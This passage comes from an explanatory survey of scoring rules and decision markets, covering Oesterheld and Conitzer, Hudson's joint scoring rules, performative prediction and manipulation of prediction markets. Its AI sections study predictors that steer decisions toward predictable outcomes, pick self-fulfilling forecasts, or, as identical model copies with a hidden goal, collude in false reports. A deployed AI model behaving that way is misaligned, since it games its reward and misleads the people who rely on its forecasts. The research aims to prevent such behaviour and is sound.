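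Expected profit meets this condition. A coin flip between a project with an expected profit of $2 million and one with $4 million has an expected profit of exactly $3 million. Expected profit minus a penalty for variance also meets it, because flipping a coin between two projects can only add uncertainty.

A broadcaster that wants to show the most suspenseful football match does not meet the convexity condition. Ignoring draws, an even match is a 50–50 mixture of a certain home win and a certain away win. If the broadcaster prefers the even match to either certain result, the mixture needs a higher number than both of its parts, which convexity rules out.

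No payment formula can avoid this. The expert could take the forecast that pays her best for the even match and submit it for a match that one side is certain to win. So her expected payment for the even match can't exceed the average of what she could earn from a certain home win and from a certain away win. At least one of these dull matches therefore pays her at least as much as the suspenseful one, and she has no reason to reject it.

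Convexity also means that a mixture of actions is never better than the best action in it, so the expert can recommend a single action rather than a lottery over actions, and the company can take that action every time.

Chen and colleagues construct the payment from the representation, using the same tangent lines that produce ordinary scoring rules. The expert names an action and forecasts its outcomes. If she forecasts honestly, her expected payment equals the number the representation assigns to that action's lottery, so she names the action with the highest number. When the representation is expected profit, her payment is the profit, whatever she forecasts. When the representation is strictly convex, she also has a strict incentive to forecast every outcome of the recommended action truthfully.

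### What else the adviser can reveal

A company that pays a fixed share learns which plant to build but not how much profit to expect, which it may need to know before it borrows money. If the company wants to maximize expected utility, the average of some numerical measure of how good the outcome is, it can learn somewhat more. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that it can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and that action's expected utility, but nothing else about the results.

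If we simply add a reward for accuracy, the expert may prefer a bad project that is easy to predict, just as she might under symmetric scores. Under the quadratic rule, for instance, an honest forecast earns her 1 for a project certain to end at the lowest of four profit levels, but only 1/4 on average for one equally likely to end at any of them.

More elaborate formulas don't help. If one project will certainly earn $5 million and another has an even chance of earning $10 million or nothing, their expected profits are equal, and an honest expert must expect the same payment for recommending either. If she expected more for recommending the certain project, she would still recommend it after the gamble became slightly better. The payment she expects for honesty can therefore depend only on expected profit. We can call the payment she expects in this example the standard payment for $5 million.

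Now suppose she is sure of $5 million, but reports a 50% chance of $5 million, a 25% chance of $10 million and a 25% chance of nothing. Would she lose anything by giving this vaguer forecast, which has the same average?

1. Someone who really believed the vaguer forecast would get the standard payment for reporting it.
2. That belief amounts to a coin flip between the certain $5 million and the gamble. So the standard payment is the average of what the vaguer report earns if the certain project is the truth and what it earns if the gamble is.
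3. Neither amount can exceed the standard payment, or somebody would gain by lying.
4. Two amounts that average to the standard payment, and never exceed it, must both equal it.

The expert therefore loses nothing by giving the vaguer report. The same is true of any misreport with the right average, except in edge cases such as a forecast that rules out an outcome she thinks possible. When there are only two outcomes, the average determines the probability, so the company loses nothing by this restriction.

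Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that the payment must be affine in the utility the company actually obtains. In other words, once the expert has reported, she receives a fixed sum plus a fixed multiple of that utility. If she reports an expected utility of m and the company obtains y, every proper rule has the form

payment = F(m) + f(m) × (y − m)

where F is a convex function and f(m) is its slope at m, which must never be negative. If she truly expects t, her expected payment is F(m) + f(m) × (t − m). As with ordinary scoring rules, this is highest when she reports t, and it then equals F(t). Because the curve never slopes downwards, she also never gains by recommending an action with a lower t. If F is strictly convex, she has a strict incentive to report the expected utility accurately, and wherever the slope is positive, she has a strict incentive to recommend the best action.

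### Selling shares at rising prices

The formula can also be read as a sale of shares. The company offers the expert shares in whichever project she recommends, and each share costs more than the one before. She buys until the next share costs as much as she expects it to pay, so the number she buys reveals the project's expected value.

In the energy company's market, each share pays $1 if the plant makes a profit and nothing otherwise. The first share costs almost nothing, and each share sold raises the price by a twentieth of a cent.

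| She recommends | Buys until the price is | Shares | Total cost | Expected value of her shares | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 40¢ (true) | 800 | $160 | $320 | $160 |
| Wind | 60¢ | 1,200 | $360 | $480 | $120 |
| Wind | 20¢ | 400 | $40 | $160 | $120 |
| Solar | 33⅓¢ (true) | 667 | $111 | $222 | $111 |

She does best by recommending wind and buying shares until the price reaches wind's true chance of success. The price schedule must be the same for every action, because if solar shares were cheaper, she might recommend solar just to buy them.

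This table is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, with the payments multiplied by 1,000. With F(m) = m², the formula becomes 2my − m². As in their rule, that gives 1 − (1 − m)² after a success (y = 1) and −m² after a failure (y = 0). Chen and Kash's version for numerical profits is the same expression. This expression fails when expected profits can be negative, because m² falls as m rises when m is below zero. A curve that always rises, such as e^m, would work for losses too.

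Oesterheld and Conitzer show that Othman and Sandholm's general description of smooth rules is a special case of their own, provided that the payment after a success rises with the reported chance p. The earlier paper seems to omit this condition. Without it, a company could pay 2 − 2p + p² after a success and p² after a failure. This rule meets Othman and Sandholm's stated conditions, but an honest report would earn less than any other.

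### Several advisers

Chen and colleagues left open how to combine recommendations from more than one expert. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer part of this question, assuming that the experts start from shared beliefs and then each observe something privately.

The company can give every expert shares on a schedule like the one above. Each expert tells the company what she observed and what she would recommend for every combination of observations the others might have made. The company combines the reports and follows, say, the majority recommendation. Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium: no expert can gain by misreporting if the others report honestly.

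Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove a limit on any other mechanism. Suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium in which the company always takes the best action given everything the experts know. Suppose also that an expert might still hold any belief about the options, whatever the others report. The mechanism must then pay her by a proper decision scoring rule.

No expert may profit when the project fails, so the company can't let experts bet against the project by selling shares short. Ordinary prediction markets depend on such bets. The energy expert, for example, earned her 22 cents by betting against solar.

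The company also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind. Suppose it is about to build solar, with an expected profit of $4 million, and an expert discovers that solar is worthless but wind would earn $4 million on average. She must expect the same payment as if she had discovered nothing, even though she has saved the company from a useless investment. This is because the recommended plant is worth $4 million either way. A prediction market, by contrast, would pay nothing, on average, to a trader who merely agreed with the price.

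Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the company could still reward useful experts by setting each expert's pay in advance. It would estimate how much it would pay to learn what an expert might know, then offer her shares or a fixed fee in proportion to that amount.

The limit doesn't apply when one expert can settle the decision alone. In their example, the first expert sometimes knows for certain which action is best. If she says so, the company follows her and gives her a share of the result. It can then pay a second expert by the ordinary quadratic rule for forecasting the outcome, because his forecast no longer influences the choice.

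### Forecasting a test instead of the outcome

Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem allows one more kind of reward for accuracy. If the company will privately observe some evidence, it can pay an expert for predicting that evidence, using any ordinary strictly proper scoring rule. Her advice doesn't affect what the company observes, so she can't make the evidence easier to predict by recommending a different action.

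*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) builds a mechanism around forecasts of this sort. The company has a noisy signal of its own about one of the options, such as the result of a small trial, and keeps it secret. The experts take turns forecasting that signal. The company pays each expert the score of their forecast minus the score of the one before it, just as in a prediction market. It then combines the final forecasts with its signal and takes the action that looks best, without randomizing. The forecasts are scored against the signal instead of the outcome of the chosen action, so the payments don't depend on the choice.

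Suppose solar and wind each start with a 50% chance of success. A signal about an option is good with probability 2/3 if the option would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. One expert sees a good signal about solar, which raises her estimate of its chance of success to 2/3. The chance that the company's signal about solar is also good is then

2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

so she raises that forecast from 50% to about 56%. (Wang and Pfeiffer's worked example has 67% here, which is the chance that the option succeeds.) A second expert sees a good signal about wind and raises the wind forecast to 56%.

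The company's own signal is about solar, and it is bad. It cancels out the good signal about solar, leaving solar at 50%. Wind is at 2/3, so the company builds wind. Under the quadratic rule, the first expert loses about 12 cents, even though she reported honestly and expected a small gain. The second expert earns nothing because the company had no signal about wind.

The experts must therefore think that the company might have a signal about any option. This mechanism only requires a chance of testing each action, whereas full-support rules require a chance of taking it.

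The noise in the signal also makes knowledge less profitable. The first expert expected to gain about 0.6 cents if the company's signal was about solar. She would have expected 5.6 cents if the company had scored her on whether solar actually succeeded. The company could make up the difference by multiplying the payments by about nine.

A company without a signal can get one from an expert in two ways. It can hire one expert as an adviser and give her a share of the profit, so she wants the company to choose well and reports her signal truthfully. The other experts then forecast her signal. Or it can use peer prediction, a family of methods that check people's reports against each other when nobody can check them against the facts. Two experts report their signals, and the company pays each for agreeing with the other. To stop them from always giving the same answer, it uses their records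 on earlier tasks to penalize agreement that doesn't depend on what they saw. Unlike a profit share, peer prediction doesn't require waiting years for the plant's results.

Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version in which the company has its own signal, using simple learning programs like those in their earlier urn experiment. Three programs forecast the signal, and a fourth learned to choose between two actions. After about five million rounds, the forecasts stopped improving, and the decisions were as good as those of an ideal reasoner who saw every signal. The fourth program was still choosing partly at random, because it needed to try both actions to learn what the forecasts meant. Wang and Pfeiffer note that a company that already knows what the forecasts mean could choose the best action every time without affecting the experts' incentives.

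The mechanism assumes that the experts' signals are related to the company's signal only through the quality of the option. This assumption fails if, for example, the company tested a wind turbine at an unusually sheltered site and one expert knows this. She earns more by forecasting a poor test result, even if she thinks wind is the better investment. The company must also prevent the experts from colluding with whoever supplies its signal, and it must report that signal honestly, even when a false report would reduce what it owes.

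### What the company gives up

A company that asks only for a recommendation learns little about the options it rejects. If the expert recommends wind and the local council then refuses planning permission, the company knows that she thought solar was no better than wind, but not whether solar is worth building. Proxy forecasting gives the company a forecast for every option, as long as it can find a suitable signal.

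Under a profit share or a decision scoring rule, the company must also put a number on how well things turned out. This is easy when the goal is profit. A government that wanted advice on schools would first have to agree on a measure of success, and the expert would then aim for that measure even where it differed from what the government wanted.

The share of the result that the company has to give the expert depends on whether she already has the information. If she does, any positive share is enough in theory, but a small share won't persuade her to pay for research. For example, 1% of a $1 million gain is $10,000, so she won't spend $50,000 on a study to produce that gain, even though the company would want her to.

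Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the safest share of profit to pay the expert when the company doesn't know which studies are possible or what they cost. They define regret as the difference between what the company earns and what it could have earned if it had known both and controlled the expert.

- With a 10% share, the expert skips the study if it costs slightly more than $100,000, and the company misses out on nearly $900,000.
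- With a 90% share, she does the study even if it costs her almost nothing, and the company gives away $900,000.
- With a 50% share, the regret is at most $500,000 whatever the study costs.

No other contract, even one that also depends on her forecast, guarantees less regret in the worst case. With n experts, the best guarantee comes from giving each expert 1/(n + 1) of the gain. The company keeps the same share, so with three experts it keeps a quarter. This guarantee holds only in the best equilibrium. In another equilibrium, nobody does any research, because each study is of little use without the others. A company that knows research is cheap compared with its value can safely offer a much smaller share.

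With a flat share, the company learns nothing about expected profit. The rising price schedule would reveal it, but can encourage the expert to do the wrong research. Suppose solar and wind each have a 50% chance of success. One study would show whether the whole energy sector is heading for a boom, which would put both chances at 80%, or a slump, which would put both at 20%. The other would help the company choose between solar and wind, raising its chance of success to 55%. Under the price schedule in the table, the expert expects to gain $250 without either study, $340 with the first and about $303 with the second. She prefers the first, although it can't change the decision. With a flat share, only the second would increase her expected gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that flat shares are the only payments that reward honest recommendations without ever making useless information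 more attractive than useful information.

The expert must also share in the losses. If her research shows that every option will lose money, she will want to leave before the company acts, and the law may limit how much the company can collect from her. This problem does not arise if the company can always choose to build nothing and lose nothing.

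## Setting equally informed forecasters against each other

A company that pays an adviser a share of the result learns little about what to expect, and it has to put a value on every possible outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, proposes a scheme that avoids both problems. Two or more forecasters with the same information each predict the outcome of every action. The decision maker takes the action that looks best, then pays each forecaster for predicting its outcome more accurately than the others.

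### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Hudson had AI forecasters in mind. Some researchers hope to make powerful AI systems safer by having them only make predictions. But a prediction can affect the world. For example, a forecast of high inflation changes what people buy, and so changes inflation. Computer scientists call this performative prediction.

A poor forecaster can look better than it is when people adapt to its predictions. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people repeatedly faced a version of Newcomb's problem with an AI predictor that followed a fixed policy. The predictor's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people adapted, mainly when it always predicted that they would take both boxes.

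Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after she has made it. They show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the forecast with the highest expected score generally isn't a fixed point.

Sometimes no fixed point exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One group of patients has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If the forecaster reports 90%, the patients get the care and their risk falls to 20%. If she reports 20%, they don't get it and their risk is 90%. Under the quadratic rule, she does best by reporting exactly 70%, which is as close as she can get to 90% without triggering the care, so the patients don't receive it.

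Other questions have several fixed points. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if that is the published forecast, but a 99% chance if the forecast is 99%, because depositors panic. Either forecast is correct once published. The quadratic rule gives an average score of 0.82 for the 10% forecast and 0.98 for the 99% forecast, so the forecaster prefers to publish 99%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could effectively choose which self-fulfilling forecast comes true. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that an AI should answer such questions with a set of values, so that it has no choice to make.

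The hospital can avoid the difficulty by asking for a separate forecast for each option. If patients get extra care, their risk is 20% whatever anyone predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that correct conditional forecasts always exist if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome.

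However, the hospital now has the same problem as the energy company. If a single forecaster is honest, the hospital provides the extra care, and she expects to score 0.68 for forecasting a 20% risk. If she falsely claims that extra care would kill everyone, the hospital withholds it, and she expects to score 0.82 for correctly forecasting a 90% risk without it.

### Why steering stops paying

Suppose the hospital asks two forecasters, Ana and Ben, who both know the true risks and report at the same time. For each option, the hospital believes the lower of the two reported risks of death, and it then chooses the option with the lowest risk. Hudson calls this an optimistic decision rule. Ana receives her score for the chosen option minus Ben's, and Ben receives his minus hers, so the payments add up to zero.

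Let q be the true risk under the chosen option, and let a and b be Ana's and Ben's forecasts for it. Under the quadratic rule, Ana's expected score is q² + (1 − q)² − 2(a − q)². Ben's is the same with b in place of a. Subtracting one from the other leaves

Ana's expected payment = 2(b − q)² − 2(a − q)²

The terms that made a predictable option more rewarding cancel out. If Ana steers the hospital towards an option whose outcome is easier to predict, Ben's score rises as much as hers, so she gains nothing. Her reward depends only on which of them makes the smaller error.

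Here is what happens when Ben is honest and Ana tries to deviate.

| Ana's forecasts (care, no care) | Hospital's choice | Ana's expected score | Ben's expected score | Ana's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90% (true) | Care | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 100%, 90% | Care | −0.60 | 0.68 | −1.28 |
| 20%, 10% | No care | −0.46 | 0.82 | −1.28 |

If she makes the care look worse than it is, the hospital believes Ben's lower figure, provides the care, and scores her on her false forecast. She can get the care withheld by making the alternative look safe, but then the hospital scores her on that lie.

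Suppose Ana and Ben both lie, claiming that care would kill everyone. The hospital withholds it, and each receives zero. But if Ana told the truth about care instead, the hospital would believe her, provide the care, and pay her an expected $1.28 at Ben's expense. If both had instead claimed that patients were safe without care, Ana could correct her own figure. The hospital would still act on Ben's, and she would again expect $1.28.

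The optimism matters because if the hospital believed the higher risk estimate for each option, Ana could block the care by overstating its risk, and the hospital would never score her on the lie.

The contest also lacks the weakness that Othman and Sandholm found in decision markets, where a trader gains by steering the decision towards an action whose earlier forecast is badly wrong. Each forecaster in the contest faces a rival who knows everything she knows, so an honest rival leaves her no error to exploit.

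### What the theorem guarantees

Hudson's main theorem covers any number of forecasters from two upwards. Each receives her own score minus the average of the others' scores, based on a symmetric, strictly proper rule such as the quadratic one. The theorem assumes that:

- every forecaster knows the true probabilities of the outcomes under every action
- each wants only to maximize her expected payment, taking the others' reports as given
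- the decision maker can rank any two forecasts consistently and follows the optimistic rule.

Honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium. There may be other equilibria, but in all of them the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the truth, and every forecaster is accurate about that action.

The proof starts from the fact that an honest forecaster never expects a negative payment, whichever action the decision maker takes. Because the payments add up to zero, every forecaster must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. A set of reports is therefore not an equilibrium if any forecaster could expect a positive payment by changing her report. Some forecaster can always do this if the reports lead to the wrong action or give a wrong forecast for the best action.

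The payment formula doesn't need to specify that death is worse than survival. Othman and Sandholm had proved that no symmetric formula could lead a single forecaster to support the best choice. Hudson proves that the only symmetric formulas that can lead several forecasters to support it are zero-sum ones, possibly with added bonuses that don't depend on the recipient's own report. Hudson concludes that AI systems are unlikely to acquire these incentives by accident.

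A hospital that is reluctant to ignore the more pessimistic of two forecasters can average their reports instead, provided its preferences meet a condition that expected utility satisfies. With three forecasters, averaging can fail. Suppose the risk without care is only 40%, and all three forecasters report that correctly but falsely claim a 100% risk with care. If one of them goes to the opposite extreme and reports 0% with care and 100% without, the averages become 67% with care and 60% without. The hospital still withholds care, so no single forecaster can profit by exposing the lie, although two acting together could.

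The actions also have to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, forecasters might predict that she won't enjoy her meal, and that prediction could lead her to order something cheap. Specifying every dish creates many more options, but she can divide them in half, ask how she would fare if she continued this process within each half, keep the better half, and repeat. With 1,024 dishes, this takes ten comparisons. In Hudson's shortcut, a forecaster predicts her final choice and she compares that dish with all the rest.

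### Forecasts for the options not taken

As long as the hospital provides the care, Ben neither gains nor loses from his forecast for patients who don't get it. Under the theorem, forecasts are what Boeken and colleagues call "observationally correct", but not necessarily "counterfactually correct".

The competition discourages very large lies. If Ben's forecast for an untaken option is inaccurate enough, Ana can profit by getting the hospital to take that option, even if she has to exaggerate its merits. But to make the hospital withhold care, she would have to report a risk below 20%, an error of more than 70 percentage points. Ben can report anything from 20% to 100% without a larger error, so the threat hardly restricts him.

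It restricts him much more when the options are close. Suppose there is also a drug that would leave patients with a 25% risk. Ana could get the hospital to choose it by claiming a risk just under 20%, an error of about five points. Ben therefore can't be off by more than about five points.

One way to make all the forecasts honest is to choose an option the forecasters disagree about whenever one exists. Hudson proves that this works when everyone knows the exact truth, but a small error in one forecast could lead to a bad decision. If Ana put the risk without care at 90% and Ben put it at 91%, the hospital might have to withhold the care to find out who was right.

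A limited lottery is safer. For example, the hospital could give a small probability to every option whose forecast risk is within ten points of the best. Forecasters would then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options. The lottery that Chen and colleagues proposed must include even disastrous actions and scale payments by known odds, but Hudson's doesn't have to do either.

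### Training AI forecasters against themselves

Hudson tested the scheme by training neural networks in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with random preferences chose actions by lottery, with better odds for those whose forecast outcomes it preferred. The training accounted for each forecast's influence on the decision, so under an ordinary score it directly rewarded steering the decision.

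In the first experiment, Hudson compared ordinary training with two zero-sum versions. One trained the network against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other randomly switched off some of a single network's units to produce two slightly different forecasts.

With ordinary training, the network became the most accurate about the chosen actions, because it steered the decision maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy and results kept improving. *Joint Scoring Rules* plots these findings as curves but doesn't give final scores in the text. It reports that the differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

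The second experiment began with a network that had already learned to steer. Hudson tried both zero-sum versions and a simpler remedy, which was to make the training ignore the forecast's influence on the decision. All three reduced the steering. The version with slightly different forecasts reduced it faster and further than the simpler remedy, but its advantage over the version with an identical copy was not statistically significant.

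These results suggest that the incentives work during training, though the environment was very small. The lottery gave every action some chance of being chosen, so the main experiments tested the randomized version of the scheme more than the one that always takes the best action. Hudson found no major change when the decision maker considered only actions of above-median value, averaged the forecasts, or used a different scoring rule.

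Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take an approach closer to the simpler remedy. They would train a predictor on fixed data, so that it is never rewarded for the effects of its forecasts. Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might still learn to pursue accuracy by any means, and start steering events once it could influence them. Bengio and colleagues answer similar worries by arguing that a predictor would be dangerous only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that their training gives it no reason to do so.

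### When the forecasters know different things

Hudson's theorem depends heavily on the forecasters being equally informed. Suppose Ben knows nothing and reports 50% for both options, and the hospital averages the forecasts. His score is 0.50 whatever happens, so it no longer cancels Ana's gain from steering. If she is honest, the hospital provides the care and she expects to earn 0.68 − 0.50, or 18 cents. If she claims a 95% risk with care, the averages are 72.5% with care and 70% without, so the hospital withholds the care and she expects to earn 0.82 − 0.50, or 32 cents.

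Private information also changes what an honest forecaster would want to report. If the hospital chooses an option partly because Ben recommended it, Ana can infer from the choice that Ben had good news. Her forecast for that option is scored only if the hospital chooses it, so she should forecast what will happen given that choice. This resembles the selection effect that distorts conditional prices.

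In a 2024 post, *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson conjectures that forecasters could pool their information by making repeated public forecasts. However, one of them might lie early to mislead the others. In *Avoiding incentives for performative prediction in AI*, a project page on the research funding site Manifund, Hudson reports that private information made no difference in the simulation, but thinks a general solution is unlikely without unrealistic assumptions.

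With AI forecasters, the decision maker can use two copies of the same model. Hudson notes that each copy must then follow CDT and treat the other's forecast as fixed. A copy that followed EDT would expect the other to make the same report, so it would expect a reward of zero whatever it reported and have no reason to be honest. Hudson and a commenter have also discussed pairing identical traders inside logical inductors, algorithms that set probabilities by running a market of simulated traders.

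### Collusion and other motives

Ana and Ben's payments add up to zero, so they can't both profit from a pact, but it doesn't cost them anything in total either. If both had some other reason to want the care withheld, they could agree to disparage it, provided that neither broke the agreement to earn $1.28 by telling the truth. Two copies of a model with the same hidden goal might well keep such an agreement.

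Ana could also get the care withheld on her own. If Ben is honest, she only has to report that the risk without it is just under 20%, at an expected cost of about 98 cents. She will do so if the hospital's mistake is worth more than that to her. The hospital can raise the cost by multiplying all the payments, but to deter her it has to know roughly how much she stands to gain.

Forecasters who can act as well as predict can also win by changing the outcome. A commenter on *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules* imagined an election that everyone expects Bob to win. One forecaster bribes Bob to drop out, then predicts that Alice will win. Zero-sum payments don't prevent this, because the bribe makes that forecaster right and the others wrong. Hudson agreed, but pointed out that by default a predictive model can only make predictions.

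### Oesterheld's simpler alternative

Oesterheld, commenting on an early version of the scheme, asked whether the competition was necessary. Decision scoring rules can already give one expert an incentive to reveal the best action. With a second expert, the hospital could pay the first a share of the result of the recommended action, and pay the second by an ordinary scoring rule for forecasting that result. The hospital would learn the best option and what to expect from it, even if the two experts had different information.

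Hudson replied that zero-sum payments don't require anyone to specify the decision maker's utility function. If people could specify what they wanted, they could train an AI to pursue it directly. *Joint Scoring Rules* adds that an adviser who earns a share of the result might gain by changing what the decision maker values or how she reports it.

Oesterheld answered that with decision scoring rules, the decision maker doesn't have to write down her values in advance and only has to judge the one outcome that occurs. Under Hudson's scheme, she has to compare whole probability distributions, which may cover an enormous number of outcomes. Oesterheld thought this was harder and might encourage forecasters to find actions whose forecasts merely looked good. Hudson considered it safer for people to choose with the forecasts in front of them, but Oesterheld pointed out that they could do this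 with decision scoring rules too.

After talking to Johannes Treutlein, who had worked on the scheme with Hudson, Oesterheld identified one clear advantage of zero-sum payments. They can serve decision makers who don't maximize expected utility, such as a broadcaster who wants to show the most suspenseful football match. No payment for a recommendation could make an expert choose that match, but competing forecasters don't care which match the broadcaster shows, so it can compare their forecasts and pick the most even match. Oesterheld doubted that this mattered much, because he found maximizing expected utility a far more plausible goal.

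## Traders with outside interests, and experience with working markets

Ana is honest about the hospital's options only while she cares more about her payment than about which option the hospital chooses. Most of the theorems on truthful forecasting assume that forecasters care only about their payment. But a trader may profit from one of the decisions, as a maker of wind turbines would in the energy market. She may also be able to change the outcome she has bet on.

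### Charging an expert for the decision she wants

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a mayor choosing between a park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain and books the hall if it is at least, say, 50%. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, who gives him a kickback if the mayor books it.

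Suppose the kickback is $50 and the mayor pays the forecaster $100 times his quadratic score. He believes the chance of rain is 40%.

| His report | Mayor books | Expected score payment | Kickback | Total | Total if the mayor deducts $50 for the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (true) | Park | $52 | $0 | $52 | $52 |
| 50% | Hall | $50 | $50 | $100 | $50 |

A ten-point lie lowers his score by only $2 and earns him $50 from the owner. The last column shows Boutilier's remedy, which he calls a compensation rule. The mayor subtracts from the score whatever the forecaster gains from her decision. The forecaster's total is then the ordinary quadratic score, so he does best by telling the truth. Boutilier proves that every strictly proper payment for such an expert is a strictly proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision.

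The mayor can keep her 50% threshold secret as long as she promises to deduct whatever the trader gains from the venue she books. If she kept the threshold secret but used an ordinary score, the trader would find it harder to profit from lying, but he could still guess the threshold.

The deduction may make the forecaster refuse to advise the mayor. If the kickback were $80 and he thought the chance of rain was 60%, he would expect a score payment of $52 and a deduction of $80, so he would owe the mayor $28 on average. He might also refuse because he expects her to book the hall without his advice, which would get him the kickback without the deduction. Paying him an extra $30 for every forecast solves both problems in this example. Counting the kickback, an honest forecast then earns him at least $80 on average, which is the most he could get by keeping quiet. Such payments are large only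 when the expert and the decision maker want different things, so Boutilier suggests choosing experts whose interests are similar to the decision maker's or small compared with hers.

A larger difficulty is that the mayor must know the size of the kickback. Suppose she deducts $50 when it is really $55. The forecaster still gains $5 if she books the hall, and overstating the chance of rain by d costs him $200 × d², so he will exaggerate by up to about 16 percentage points to reach the threshold. If the mayor pays ten times as much for accuracy, he will exaggerate by at most 5 points. Lies of this size affect her decision only when the true chance is close to 50%, where she has little preference between the venues. Boutilier derives general limits on the decision maker's loss from such lies. He also shows that she can save money by making the penalties for error steep only near the thresholds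 where her decision changes.

Compensation rules don't solve the problem of untested forecasts, because in Boutilier's model everyone can observe the weather wherever the ceremony takes place. They also become expensive in a market. Suppose a second forecaster, who would also get $50 from the owner, thinks the day will be dry. If he corrects the first forecast, the mayor will move the ceremony to the park and he will lose his $50. He will stay out of the market unless the mayor makes up the loss. Boutilier concludes that even when all the experts have the same interests, the mayor's subsidy seems bound to grow in proportion to their number.

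### When manipulators attract better-informed traders

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson responds to the worry that coal and oil companies would distort markets on climate change. Suppose a contract is worth 40 cents, and a company buys at 60 cents to make a policy look good. Anyone who knows the true value can sell to the company and expect to make 20 cents per contract, even without knowing what the company wants. Traders who expect such opportunities have more reason to trade and to study the question, so the price may be more accurate than if nobody wanted to manipulate it.

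Hanson accepts that a single purchase can raise the price, because other traders can't be sure whether the buyer knows something. His claim is about the average effect of potential manipulators, once other traders have responded to the possibility of manipulation.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which one trader wants the price to be near a target that the other traders don't know. The target the other traders expect on average has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make the price more accurate on average, because it increases the returns to informed traders.

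The argument requires informed traders with enough money to bet against the manipulator. *Manipulation resistance of futarchy*, a question posted on a discussion forum, describes a case where they might not be able to stop her. Suppose there are 1,000 conditional shares, each worth $40 if a policy passes, and one trader would gain $10,000 from the policy. She can pay up to $50 for every share without losing money overall, while traders with no outside interest will pay no more than $40.

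This objection is strongest when the number of shares is fixed. If other traders can create and sell 9,000 new contracts, she has to spread her $10,000 over ten times as many purchases and can overpay by only $1 each. But the sellers need money to back those contracts, and Pork, Inc. could exploit that need because its opponents had to tie up capital in bets that would probably be cancelled.

Refunds cause a further problem for Hanson's argument. If a manipulator gets an option rejected by betting that it will do badly, the informed traders who bet against her only get their money back.

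### Betting on an event and then causing it

A trader may also try to change the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 when a factory shuts down costs 10 cents, anyone who can shut the factory down can turn $10 into $100. A contract priced at p returns 1/p times the investment to someone who makes the event happen, so the return is greatest for the least expected events. One name for this is the entropy-market problem, since it is usually easier to cause unexpected destruction than to create something unexpected and good.

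One proposed fix changes how much money each side has to put down. A trader who bets on an event with a price p below 50 cents must also deposit a reserve of 1 − 2p, which she gets back whatever happens. A trader who bets against the event receives a loan of the same size. These are the amounts for one contract on the factory shutdown:

| Bet | Trader puts down | If the factory shuts | If it stays open | Return if right |
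|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on a shutdown | 10¢ | Receives $1 | Receives nothing | 900% |
| Ordinary, against a shutdown | 90¢ | Receives nothing | Receives $1 | 11% |
| Adjusted, on a shutdown | 90¢ | Receives $1.80 | Receives 80¢ | 100% |
| Adjusted, against a shutdown | 10¢ | Owes 80¢ | Receives 20¢ | 100% |

A saboteur and a guard now both double their money if they succeed, whatever the price. The profit on each contract hasn't changed, but a saboteur can afford fewer contracts. With $90, and ignoring the effect of her purchases on the price, she could buy 900 ordinary contracts and make $810. With the reserve, she can buy only 100 and make $90.

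The fix also reduces the reward for honestly foreseeing a rare event from 900% to 100%, and a trader who can cause a shutdown still doubles her money by doing so. If the market only demanded reserves, outside lenders could undo the fix by lending traders the money, since the traders are certain to get their reserves back. Using the reserves to fund the loans to the other side makes this harder, because anyone who bets on the shutdown then bears the risk that the losers won't pay.

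Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) look for prediction mechanisms that give nobody an incentive to do something that the person who asked for the forecasts would not want. They call such mechanisms principal-aligned. Their examples of mechanisms without this property are a market on terrorist attacks that encourages terrorism and a company's internal market on a product launch that encourages sabotage.

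The quadratic rule isn't principal-aligned. An expert who reports a 20% chance that the energy company's plant will make a profit scores −0.28 after a profit and 0.92 after a loss, so once she has reported, she is $1.20 better off if the plant makes a loss. Under Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric rule, the same report pays 0.36 after a profit and −0.04 after a loss. Under this rule, an expert who reports p earns 2p more after a success than after a failure, so she never gains by causing a failure.

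The asymmetric rule loses this property in a market that pays each trader the new score minus the old one. A trader who lowers the forecast from 60% to 20% loses 48 cents if the plant makes a profit and gains 32 cents if it doesn't, so she again has a reason to sabotage it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's ban on short selling removes that incentive, because an expert who can only hold shares in a project never profits from its failure.

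The company can keep everyone's interests aligned by paying each expert for her own forecast without subtracting the previous one, but then its costs grow with the number of experts. Shi and colleagues prove that with n experts, any principal-aligned mechanism will in the worst case cost on the order of n times as much as one that doesn't have to be principal-aligned.

### An experiment with two urns

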